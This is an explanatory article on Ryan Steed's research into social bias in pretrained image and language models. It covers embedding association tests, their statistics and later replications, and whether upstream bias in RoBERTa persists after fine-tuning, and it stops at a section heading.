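# Ryan Steed's research on where social bias enters pretrained AI models and whether it reaches their users

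## Pretrained models, social bias and how association tests work

A pretrained model is a machine learning model that a developer trains once, on a large general dataset, and that other people then adapt to many tasks. They usually adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. This changes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Because few organisations can afford to pretrain a model but many can afford to fine-tune one, a great many products are built on a handful of pretrained models. The general datasets come largely from the web, which is full of stereotypes about women, Black people and old people, and a pretrained model can absorb them. It is a separate question whether this affects the people whom products built on the model rank or reject.

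Between 2020 and 2022, Ryan Steed studied where social bias enters pretrained AI models and whether it reaches their users. Steed took a doctorate in machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University and defended the dissertation in May 2025, according to Steed's homepage. Steed is now a research scientist at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to NIST's staff page for Steed (2025). Purdue University's page about the centre describes it as the AI industry's main point of contact within the US government for testing commercial systems.

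The earliest of the three papers is about whether the features a face recognition model computes from a photograph carry the snap judgements people make about a stranger's competence or trustworthiness. Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, asked whether image models trained without labels still pick up racial and gender stereotypes. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, asked whether a language model's social biases survive fine-tuning and become harmful behaviour on the task. The claim that they do is the bias transfer hypothesis. If it holds, one repair to the pretrained model could prevent harm in every system built on it, a possibility that Steed and colleagues spelled out in their conference slides. Otherwise, developers have to make the repair elsewhere. The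 research progressed from finding bias inside a model to testing whether it reaches users, though Steed did not present the papers as one programme.

### One hiring classifier, stage by stage

Suppose a hospital group wants software that finds surgeons by reading online biographies, so that recruiters can invite them to apply. Steed and Caliskan cite a real example of similar hiring software, from the company HireVue, which used vision and language models to evaluate candidates' video interviews. The hospital group's developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on thousands of biographies labeled by occupation. The finished classifier misses female surgeons more often than male ones, and the developer wants to know why.

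In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) sort the sources of harm by the stage at which each enters. They argue that "biased data", the usual explanation, is too broad to help anyone fix the problem.

Pretraining text may cause problems even when it describes the world accurately, which Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and an accurate sample of writing about chief executives would reflect that. Text in which most surgeons are "he" is biased in the same way. The text may also contain too little about some group, which is representation bias. Suresh and Guttag's example is ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, of which about 45% come from the United States and 1% from China. Classifiers trained on it do worse at recognising a bridegroom in photographs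 from Pakistan or India.

Pretraining then turns the text into embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, sentences or images. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. If "surgeon" appears mostly in the same contexts as male words, its embedding will be closer to theirs. Upstream bias, which many papers call intrinsic bias, is bias measured in the pretrained model before any adaptation.

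The next source of bias is the fine-tuning data and their labels. The biographies have their own skew, such as in the share of surgeons' biographies that use "she"; this is dataset bias. Labels can also be biased in a way that more data will not fix. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector fails on women, and who reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague also collects more examples of women, for a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, but nothing changes. That model was trained on people's ratings of earlier candidates, which stood in for actual qualification, and the raters marked women down. For the hospital, a label such as "a recruiter found this surgeon promising" is therefore much riskier than "this person is a surgeon".

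Testing can miss the fault if few of the test biographies belong to female surgeons, because errors on those few will barely lower the overall accuracy figure. Problems can also arise when people use the model. Suresh and Guttag give the case of a judge who reads a risk score in a way its designers never modelled. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, describes a common pattern in which staff rely too much on a tool that was meant to assist them and let it decide on its own. The hospital's recruiters might at first read the classifier's list alongside other applications, and later read only the list.

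Downstream bias, which many papers call extrinsic bias, is unequal behaviour of the adapted model on its task. Here one could measure it by comparing how often the classifier correctly identifies surgeons from "she" biographies and from "he" biographies. The definitions don't guarantee that this gap changes when upstream bias does, and three or four other factors also affect it.

Suresh and Guttag also adopt a distinction from Barocas and colleagues (2017) between allocative harm, when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, and representational harm, when it diminishes a group's identity. A search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records next to African American names causes representational harm even if no one acts on them. If a lender sees one and turns the applicant down, the harm is also allocative. A surgeon who never gets the hospital's invitation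 suffers allocative harm too. A language model that assigns a low probability to "she is a surgeon" causes representational harm by stereotyping women, even if no employer ever uses it.

Steed and colleagues define bias as statistical associations that result in allocative or representational harm to historically marginalised groups. They link upstream bias mainly to stereotyping and denigration, which are representational harms. If the bias transfer hypothesis fails, upstream bias could still cause these harms, but removing it would be a poor way to prevent allocative harms such as the surgeon's missed invitation.

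### From reaction times to word embeddings

To measure upstream bias, researchers borrowed a method from social psychology, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz published in 1998. A participant at a keyboard sorts words as fast as possible. In one round, one key is for flowers and pleasant words, and the other is for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words, and insects with pleasant ones. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words, and the difference in speed is used to measure how strongly they associate the two. The effect size is the difference between the average response times (after a logarithmic transformation) divided by their standard deviation. The flower test gave an effect size of 1.35 with 32 participants, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. This test is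 a good check on the method because a preference for flowers over insects is uncontroversial. The same procedure with European American and African American names gave an effect size of 1.17 in favour of the European American names, with 26 participants.

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested word embeddings instead of human participants and measured closeness between embeddings instead of response speed. They downloaded GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained embeddings that its makers had computed from 840 billion words of web text. GloVe represents each word as 300 numbers, derived from the words that occur within a ten-word window of it. Their Word Embedding Association Test gave rise to what the field calls embedding association tests, which measure whether one group's embeddings lie closer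 than another's to those of a given attribute, such as "pleasant".

Every human association they tested reappeared. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were (effect size 1.50), as were European American names compared with African American names (1.41). Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (1.81).

Caliskan and colleagues also ran a test with names from a hiring experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names, and the European American names were 50% more likely to bring an interview. Caliskan and colleagues dropped the rare names and again found a pleasantness gap, of 1.50 with one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with another. This is suggestive because the web text and the employers were biased in the same direction,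 but it does not show that software using these embeddings would reject anyone. Caliskan and colleagues call an association "stereotyped" and an action based on it "prejudiced", and they wrote only that résumé screening that absorbed such stereotypes "may result in prejudiced outcomes".

They also found that, across 50 occupations, the strength of the embeddings' association between an occupation's name and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women who held that job in the United States in 2015. Tests like this therefore partly measure a reasonably accurate record of who does which jobs, which is an example of what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. A hospital hiring surgeons may still not want its software to use that record.

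### The formulas, with an example

Steed and Caliskan's test for images uses the same formulas as the word test, so they are worth working through once by hand. Closeness between two embeddings means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when one treats each list of numbers as an arrow:

$$\cos(w,a)=\frac{w\cdot a}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the arrows' lengths, so the result runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

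Let $X$ and $Y$ be two equally large sets of target items, say European American and African American names, and let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of attribute items, say pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single item $w$ is its average similarity to $A$ minus its average similarity to $B$:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A positive value means that $w$ lies nearer the pleasant words. The effect size $d$ compares the two groups:

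$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

In an example with two items per group, those in $X$ have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and those in $Y$ have 0.02 and −0.02. The group averages are 0.08 and 0, so the numerator is 0.08. The average of all four is 0.04, and they deviate from it by 0.06, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.06. The squared deviations add up to 0.008. Dividing by four gives 0.002, whose square root, the population standard deviation, is about 0.0447. So $d$ = 0.08 / 0.0447, or about 1.79.

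Software may give a different $d$ for the same data. May and colleagues (2019) report in the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* that the 2017 test used the sample standard deviation, which divides by three here instead of four and lowers $d$ to about 1.55.

The effect size $d$ measures how cleanly the two groups separate, relative to the spread of the items in the test. It does not measure how strong the associations are. If all four were divided by 100, to 0.0010, 0.0006, 0.0002 and −0.0002, the numerator would shrink to 0.0008 and the standard deviation to 0.000447, and $d$ would still be 1.79. Adding 0.5 to every association would not change $d$ either, although both groups would then lie far nearer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones.

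With groups of equal size, the effect size $d$ also cannot exceed 2. If the average of $X$ lies a distance $\delta$ above the overall average, the average of $Y$ lies $\delta$ below it, so the numerator is $2\delta$. The overall variance equals $\delta^2$ plus the average variance inside the groups, so the standard deviation is at least $\delta$ and $d$ is at most 2. It reaches 2 only when all the items within each group have identical associations. The more familiar version of Cohen's $d$ divides by the spread inside the groups and has no such limit (in the example it would be 4). The career result of 1.81 is close to the maximum, which is about 1.94 for 16 names when using the sample standard deviation. Caliskan and colleagues caution against comparing their values with human ones, since the "subjects" of the word test are words and not people. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that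 the test systematically overestimates bias, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites this result as a reason to treat the test's output warily.

A large $d$ may also be an accident of how the embeddings happen to lie in space, as *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) points out, and the permutation test guards against that. It starts from the total of the associations in $X$ minus the total of those in $Y$, a difference with the symbol $s(X,Y,A,B)$. It then reshuffles the target items into two new groups $X_i$ and $Y_i$ of equal size, in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these partitions that do at least as well as the real one:

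$$p=\Pr_i\left[s(X_i,Y_i,A,B)\geq s(X,Y,A,B)\right]$$

There are only six ways to split four items into two pairs. The real grouping gives 0.16 − 0 = 0.16. The other five give 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.16. Only the real grouping reaches 0.16, so $p$ is 1/6, or about 0.17, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Four items can never give a lower $p$, however extreme their associations, because the real grouping always counts as one of the six.

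The 2017 paper prints the formula with ">" instead of "≥", which would give this example a p-value of zero. The difference matters to anyone who counts partitions directly, but it didn't affect the paper's own results. May and colleagues explain that Caliskan and colleagues fitted a normal curve to 100,000 random reshufflings, and exact ties have zero probability on a continuous curve.

With three items per group, there are only 20 possible partitions, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.05. Four items per group allow 70 partitions, and eight, the number of names on each side of the career test, allow 12,870. Steed and Caliskan therefore warn that an insignificant result does not necessarily indicate a lack of bias, since a test with few items may be unable to detect it.

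## 2020 to 2021: measuring bias in pretrained image models

### First impressions of faces

People judge whether a stranger looks competent or trustworthy within about a second of seeing the face. These judgements don't predict what the person is like, but they do predict some outcomes, such as who wins elections. In *A Set of Distinct Facial Traits Learned by Machines Is Not Predictive*, Steed and Caliskan (2021) tested whether a model can learn these judgements from the features that face recognition software extracts.

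They used FaceNet, a popular face recognition model pretrained on photographs of celebrities, to turn each face into 128 numbers. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict six kinds of first impression from those numbers. The faces were computer-generated and hairless. About 300 were generated at random, and another 1,875 were versions of 75 base faces that psychologists had altered to look more or less trustworthy, competent and so on.

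When the training data included both altered and random faces, the model's predictions correlated with the labels at 0.98 to 0.99. These correlations are less impressive than they sound because the label of an altered face was the amount of alteration the psychologists had aimed for, and versions of the same base face could appear in both the training and the test data. When Steed and Caliskan trained on the altered faces alone and tested on the random ones, the correlation fell to 0.13 for trustworthiness and 0.72 for dominance, with the other four traits in between. People had largely agreed with one another about the random faces, so their judgments had a pattern the model could have learned. The candidate the model scored as more competent won in 45.7% of races for governor and 67.9% of Senate races, and neither figure differs significantly from chance.

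Steed and Caliskan first posted the study in February 2020 as *Machines Learn Appearance Bias in Face Recognition*. The October revision had the present title, which is nearly the opposite claim.

They give two explanations for the failure. FaceNet's features distinguish individuals, so they may leave out whatever drives first impressions. The altered faces may also be poor training data, because the features that the psychologists changed shift impressions of those faces but don't predict impressions of random or real ones.

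Later evidence favours the second explanation. Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, fitted linear models to people's ratings of 183 real photographs, using features from a different face recognition network. Across several sets of new faces, including 300 computer-generated ones, the average correlation with people's ratings was 0.55. Face recognition features therefore carry enough information to reproduce snap judgements when a model is fitted to ratings of real faces. But the predictions were not specific to the impression each model was fitted to. In one test set, the model fitted to trustworthiness ratings was better at predicting how feminine or how criminal a face looked to people than how trustworthy it looked. A company selling an "employability" score built this way could therefore hardly know which impression the score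 measured.

### A test for images without labels

In the face study, the bias came from the human ratings. For the next paper, Steed and Caliskan chose two models that had been trained on ImageNet images without any labels. iGPT reads a version of each picture shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and learns to predict the next pixel, much as a language model predicts the next word. SimCLRv2 makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, blurring and distorting the colours, and learns to give both copies similar embeddings.

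Every layer of such a network produces its own embedding, so Steed and Caliskan had to choose which to use. They picked the layers from which a simple classifier recognises objects best, which for iGPT meant the 20th of 48. They expected stereotypes to be strongest there, because stereotyped pictures tend to include particular objects, such as sports equipment in pictures of men.

Their Image Embedding Association Test applies the formulas of the word test to pictures. An image search for "pleasantness" brings up mostly cartoons and pictures of the word itself, so Steed and Caliskan took eleven words that people had rated as pleasant and easy to picture, such as "ocean", "rainbow" and "baby", and eleven unpleasant ones, such as "morgue", "jail" and "vomit". They collected five pictures for each word. Where a psychological test already had pictures, they mostly reused them. Otherwise they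 searched Google Images for the test's words and took the first results that met their rules: a real object or person, a plain background where possible, and no text or watermark.

Steed and Caliskan ran 15 tests copied from human Implicit Association Tests. Nine compare how strongly two groups are associated with pleasantness, and the other six concern stereotypes, such as associating men with careers and women with families. They report that eight tests matched the human bias. The table lists those eight and the race test, which did not match.

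| Test | Images per group | iGPT: d (p) | SimCLRv2: d (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 (0.07) | 1.69 (<0.001) |
| Men / women, career / family | 40 | 0.62 (<0.01) | 0.74 (<0.001) |
| Men / women, science / liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.67) |
| Other people / Arab-Muslims, pleasant / unpleasant | 10 | 0.86 (0.02) | 1.06 (<0.01) |
| Light / dark skin, pleasant / unpleasant | 7 | 1.26 (<0.01) | −0.19 (0.71) |
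| White / Black people, tools / weapons | 6 | 0.86 (0.07) | 1.38 (<0.01) |
| The same, with modern tools and weapons | 6 | 0.88 (0.06) | 1.28 (0.01) |
| Thin / fat people, pleasant / unpleasant | 10 | 1.67 (<0.001) | −0.30 (0.74) |
| European / African Americans, pleasant / unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |

### Eight passes out of fifteen

The count of eight is generous. It includes the flowers and insects test, which checks the method rather than measuring a social bias, and it includes the weapon test twice, with the same photographs of people. A test also counted as a pass if p was below 0.1 in either model, so each test had two chances to meet a lenient threshold.

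If there were no real associations, about a tenth of the 15 tests, or 1.5, would pass by luck with one model. With two independent models, the chance that a test's p-value falls below 0.1 in at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, so the expected number is 2.85. If the tests were also independent of one another, eight or more would pass about 0.3% of the time. Without the flower test and one of the weapon tests, six of 13 passed, against an expected 2.5, and six or more would pass by luck about 2% of the time. The lenient threshold doesn't matter much, since all eight tests that passed have a p-value below 0.05 in at least one model.

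Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the results, although these percentages overstate the evidence against it because the tests are not independent. Nine of the tests use the same pleasant and unpleasant pictures, and both models were tested on the same photographs of people. The most solid results are those found in both models. Three distinct social biases are statistically significant in both: associations of men with careers, Arab-Muslims with unpleasantness, and Black people with weapons. Only the first two are significant in both at the 0.05 level.

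Steed and Caliskan also checked the false-positive rate, which they say earlier work on association tests had not done. They shuffled the flower, insect, pleasant and unpleasant pictures into 1,000 random groupings, and 10.3% of these gave a p-value below 0.1, close to the 10% expected by chance. This shows that the p-values are calculated correctly, but not that a positive result reflects the association being tested, because shuffling also breaks up any irrelevant difference between the groups of pictures.

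The flower test itself illustrates the problem. "Flower" is one of the eleven pleasant words and "roach" is one of the unpleasant ones, so the test partly compares flowers with flowers and insects with insects. A model could lean towards the right answer just by recognising what is in the picture. ("Butterfly" is also on the pleasant list, which pulls the other way.)

Steed and Caliskan attribute the seven failed tests to small picture sets. That is plausible for the disability test, which had four pictures per group, but it can't be the full explanation. The weapon test passed with six per group. The race test also had six, and both models' results were in the opposite direction from people's, though the effects were not significant.

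### New photographs, new results

Steed and Caliskan collected a second set of photographs to study combinations of race and gender: 20 each of White men, White women, Black men and Black women. They tested these only on iGPT. Comparing all 40 White people with all 40 Black people on pleasantness gave an effect size of 1.16, with p below 0.001. The earlier race test had given −0.62 for the same model, with the same number of pleasant and unpleasant pictures. The two tests differed mainly in their photographs of people.

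The gender results also changed with the new photographs. The association of men with science fell from 0.44 to 0.00, while the career association rose from 0.62 to 0.81. Steed and Caliskan acknowledge that a positive result shows only that these particular sets of pictures differ, and that it extends to the social groups only if the pictures represent them well. It is hard to represent a group well with six photographs.

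They tested three predictions from social psychology. The first is that combinations of race and gender produce biases that race and gender don't explain separately. The second is that bias between races looks mostly like the bias between men of those races, and the third is that bias between genders looks mostly like the bias between White men and White women. The pleasantness results fit reasonably well. White women were more associated with pleasantness than White men were (0.79), but Black women and Black men didn't differ significantly (0.17). The gap between White women and Black men was 1.46.

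In the text, Steed and Caliskan call the difference between White women and Black women insignificant, but their table lists it as 1.51, with p below 0.001. The January 2021 version, in the conference's own format, still contains both the statement and the figure. The table is almost certainly right. White women scored well above White men, who scored well above Black women (0.83), so the gap between White and Black women has to be the sum of those two gaps. Using the table's figure weakens the support for the second prediction, because the gap between White and Black men (0.88) is only slightly closer to the overall gap of 1.16 than the women's gap of 1.51 is.

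The results of the stereotype tests fit the predictions less well, and Steed and Caliskan call them contradictory. White men were more associated with careers than White women were (0.97), but Black men were more associated with careers than White men were (0.89). White men were more associated with science than Black women were (0.80), but not more than White women were (−0.37, not significant). The abstract's claim that the results "closely match" the three hypotheses is fair only for the pleasantness tests.

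### Web photographs as the proposed source

Steed and Caliskan propose that the models, which were trained without labels, learned these associations from the way people appear in photographs on the web. Other researchers had found that in OpenImages, a collection scraped from the photo site Flickr, women appear more often in homes and hotels, and men more often on building and industrial sites. ImageNet also comes largely from Flickr. A model that learns which things appear together could link women with home even if its training data never included the word "woman".

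This hypothesis is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test it. Steed and Caliskan didn't count such scenes in ImageNet or retrain a model on altered pictures. They suggest, for example, that White people may appear more often with wedding paraphernalia, and they say "wedding" is one of the pleasant words, but the word isn't on the list in their appendix. They acknowledge that ImageNet may not represent the pictures now on the web, and that its makers built it for recognising objects, not people. Caliskan and Steed were less cautious in a later policy article, *Managing the risks of inevitably biased visual artificial intelligence systems* (2022), where they wrote that their research shows bias in the image datasets themselves.

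The paper also includes a small experiment on the images a model generates, rather than on its embeddings. Steed and Caliskan took artificial portraits of five women and five men, cropped them below the neck, and had iGPT, which can complete a picture from its top part, complete each one eight times. For the women, 52.5% of the completions (21 of 40) showed a bikini or a low-cut top. For the men, 7.5% (3 of 40) were shirtless or in low-cut tops, and 42.5% (17 of 40) wore suits or other career clothing. Ten faces are too few to give a reliable rate, and Steed and Caliskan call the experiment a qualitative case study, but the gap between 21 and 3 is large enough to take seriously.

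iGPT generates pictures from its final layer, which looked almost free of bias in the association tests. Only two of the 15 tests found the expected bias there. The flower test came out slightly reversed (−0.32) and the weapon test strongly reversed (−1.64). Someone who had tested only that layer might have declared the model safe for generating pictures of people. The experiment is an early example of the weak match between upstream and downstream measures that Steed's next paper found in a language model.

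### Brightness, layers and training methods

Steed and Caliskan released their pictures and software in a public code repository, *Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT)*, and other researchers soon ran the tests on more models. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) reported 39 association tests on 11 models. The models shared one architecture, were all trained on ImageNet without labels, and differed only in training method. At a threshold of 0.01, a model trained to tell which way up a picture was showed no biases in its final layer, while models trained by contrastive methods, the family that includes SimCLR, showed between 8 and 12. More accurate models did not consistently show more biases.

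Their most damaging finding came from a control test on a network with random weights, which had not been trained on any pictures but still showed many "biases". When they scrambled the pixels of the target pictures for 13 of these, leaving only noise in the original colours, 11 still appeared. Sirotkin and colleagues suggest this is because the pleasant pictures are brighter than the unpleasant ones, and photographs of light-skinned people are brighter than photographs of dark-skinned people.

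Sirotkin and colleagues found that many of the biases in the earliest layers, where networks respond to simple features like brightness, concerned skin tone and weight. Those were two of iGPT's largest effects in the 2021 results (1.26 and 1.67), and SimCLRv2, which learns from colour-distorted copies, showed neither. Steed and Caliskan had tried to control for lighting and colour by using several pictures per word and plain backgrounds. That helps with accidents in single pictures, but pictures of sunsets will be brighter than pictures of morgues however many there are. Brightness is a less obvious explanation for the career result, and it can't explain why networks with different training gave such different counts on the same pictures.

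Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, looked at the direction of biases as well as their number, and found that models trained on the same images can have opposite biases. In the test comparing European Americans with Native Americans, the effect size was 0.84 for ViT-DINO and −1.15 for ViT-MAE. The flower test came out negative in four of their six main models, which is worrying because that test is supposed to validate the method. Repeating a test on the same model also gave different results. For the largest public version of iGPT, Brinkmann and colleagues report 0.13 on the weapon test, while Steed and Caliskan reported 0.86.

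All six models did, however, associate women with family more than they did men, and Arab-Muslims with unpleasantness more than they did other people. These are the same two biases that were statistically significant at the 0.05 level in both of Steed and Caliskan's models. The agreement is encouraging, but all these studies used the same photographs, so a quirk in the photographs could explain it.

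Brinkmann and colleagues also came closer than anyone in 2021 to testing the web-photograph hypothesis. They used an image generator to swap the gender of people in 159,393 ImageNet pictures, then trained three models further on the edited pictures. The measured gender bias fell from 0.65 to 0.45 in one model, barely moved in another (1.41 to 1.39) and rose slightly in the third (0.59 to 0.64). When they trained the last two from scratch on the original and edited pictures together, bias again fell in one and rose slightly in the other. If the associations came simply from what appears together in the pictures, bias should have fallen in all three models. However, the edited pictures added only about an eighth to ImageNet, so this was a weak test.

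Steed and Caliskan had anticipated part of this criticism. After seeing how much iGPT's layers differed, they concluded that bias depends on the choice of model as well as on the training data.

### 131 models and their training data

The best support for the role of data came from a much larger study. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) tested 131 versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with their captions. The models covered 26 training datasets and 55 architectures, and ranged from about 100 million to 5 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The study ran 26 association tests on each model, using pictures, text or both. Of the 3,406 results, 79% were in the expected direction.

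Ghate and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how each factor influenced the effect size. The choice of dataset mattered, but architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect. They compared every other dataset with CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names in the captions with a generic word for "person". Most of the other dataset families were associated with effect sizes 0.3 to 0.4 higher. The largest increase, 0.61, was for a dataset that a neural network had filtered to improve the accuracy of models trained on it.

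This doesn't necessarily contradict the two studies in which the training method mattered so much, because the comparisons are different. Sirotkin and colleagues varied the method and held the data fixed, while Ghate and colleagues compared models trained on different data by the same basic method. Both factors can matter, and neither study measured which matters more. The support that Ghate and colleagues provide for the 2021 paper is also not independent, since Caliskan co-wrote both papers.

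The regression also pools tests about people with tests about flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons, so a dataset that raises the average effect size doesn't necessarily make a model more prejudiced. In the picture-only tests, models that were more accurate on 35 image tasks had larger effects for flowers and insects (a correlation of 0.55) and for instruments and weapons (0.81), but the correlation for race was weaker (0.35). The dataset effect may partly reflect how well a model has learned to tell things apart.

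## 2022: does bias in a language model survive fine-tuning?

The image tests measured associations inside pretrained models without adapting the models to any task. Steed and colleagues then tested the bias transfer hypothesis in a language model. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model's biases carry over into harmful behaviour on the task it is adapted to. Steed and colleagues also describe a weaker form, which they credit to Bommasani and colleagues (2021), in which the pretrained model at least mostly determines the harm that the adapted model does.

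Even if the hypothesis is true, removing bias from the pretrained model once will protect the systems built on it only if their fine-tuning data don't reintroduce the same bias.

### Earlier evidence from word embeddings

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, asked whether the Word Embedding Association Test predicts how biased a finished application will be. They made many versions of two common kinds of word embeddings, word2vec and fastText, some less biased than the original and some more. They then used these in systems for detecting hate speech in English and Spanish, and in systems for coreference resolution (working out whom a word such as "she" refers to).

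The test score did not reliably predict the applications' bias. For coreference, the two had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec, but not with fastText. For hate speech in English there was no overall relationship, and in Spanish some of the correlations were negative. The link was unreliable even though Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had favoured it by keeping the embeddings frozen while training the applications, so that the training could not overwrite the bias.

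One objection is that the association test used general lists of career and family words, while the applications involved other words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reports a re-analysis with word lists drawn from the downstream tests. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed close to zero for hate speech, so the objection is partly right. But even for coreference, embeddings that scored zero on the association test produced a gap of about 0.1 in the system's accuracy score (F1) between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

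Using the same dataset for both measures can also make the link between upstream and downstream bias look stronger than it is. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an upstream measure that had correlated strongly with downstream bias when researchers computed both on the same dataset. When the upstream measure was computed on different text, the correlation vanished (r² = 0.025).

To deal with this problem, Steed and colleagues measured upstream and downstream bias on the same occupations and identity terms, and changed the pretrained model to see whether the adapted model changed too.

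### Two tasks and their measures

Steed and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters that its developers had pretrained on 165 GB of internet text. The first task was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography. The dataset had over 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations, each written with either "he" or "she". They used a version without these pronouns, so the classifier could pick up gender only from other clues, such as the word "mother".

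The true positive rate is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. The downstream measure for occupation $y$ divides this rate for "she" biographies by the rate for "he" biographies:

$$\text{TPR ratio}_y=\frac{P(\hat Y=y\mid \text{she},\,Y=y)}{P(\hat Y=y\mid \text{he},\,Y=y)}$$

Here $Y$ is the true occupation and $\hat Y$ the predicted one. A ratio below 1 means that the classifier misses women more often.

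The upstream measure uses short sentences such as "she is a nurse". It compares the probability $p$ that the pretrained model gives a pronoun in that sentence with the probability $\pi$ that it gives the same pronoun when the occupation is hidden:

$$\text{PRB}_y=\log\frac{p_{y,\text{she}}}{\pi_{y,\text{she}}}-\log\frac{p_{y,\text{he}}}{\pi_{y,\text{he}}}$$

Suppose including "nurse" in a sentence raises the probability of "she" from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers that of "he" from 0.6 to 0.3. The measure is then log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39. Dividing by $\pi$ keeps a generally higher probability of "he" from counting as an association with nurses.

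The second task was to detect toxic comments, using just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had labelled as toxic or not. The worry here is that a classifier might flag harmless comments because they mention a group. Steed and colleagues examined 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim". The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier wrongly flags, and the downstream measure compares this rate for comments that mention term $i$ with the rate for all comments:

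$$\text{FPR ratio}_i=\frac{P(\hat T=1\mid I=i,\,T=0)}{P(\hat T=1\mid T=0)}$$

where $T=1$ means that a comment is toxic and $\hat T=1$ that the classifier flags it. This follows the paper's description in words. The equation printed in the paper has the two labels the other way round, which would measure how often the classifier lets toxic comments through. The same swap appears in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024), which reports a near-repeat of the experiment on the older language model BERT.

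To measure upstream bias, Steed and colleagues had RoBERTa fill in the blank in sentences such as "my gay friend is ...". They then used a separate sentiment classifier to score how negative RoBERTa's 20 most likely words were.

### Changing the model before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues altered the pretrained model in three ways. The most drastic was to skip pretraining and start fine-tuning from random weights. They also added random noise to the embedding matrix, which stores a vector for each word or piece of a word.

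The third alteration was SentDebias, a debiasing method that Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*. It starts from sentences that contain a gendered word and makes a copy of each with the other gender's word, such as "woman" for "man". A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then finds the few directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ in the embedding space that best capture the gender differences. The method subtracts whatever part of an embedding $h$ lies along those directions:

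$$\hat h=h-\gamma\sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle h,v_j\rangle v_j$$

The angle brackets stand for the same product of two lists as the top line of the cosine formula. Liang and colleagues' method has $\gamma=1$, which leaves nothing along the gender directions. Steed and colleagues added the multiplier $\gamma$ and tried values up to 50. The remaining gender component is $1-\gamma$ times the original, so values above 1 reverse it rather than remove more of it, and $\gamma=50$ also makes it 49 times as large.

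The table gives the correlation, across occupations or identity terms, between bias after each change and bias in the ordinary pretrained model. Steed and colleagues report results for SentDebias only for the biographies.

| Change to the model | Biographies: upstream | Biographies: downstream | Comments: upstream | Comments: downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
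| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | – |

Without pretraining, the upstream pattern disappears, as expected, but fine-tuning on the biographies still produces almost the same downstream pattern. After debiasing with SentDebias, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". If it recognised 80% of the male surgeons, it would recognise about 62% of the female ones.

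A high correlation means that the same occupations fare worst, but the gaps can still differ in size. If every gap halved on the logarithmic scale that Steed and colleagues used, the correlation would still be 1. In their plots, the gaps for the biographies stayed about the same size. For the comments, noise or a lack of pretraining modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink.

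### Upstream bias and dataset bias compared

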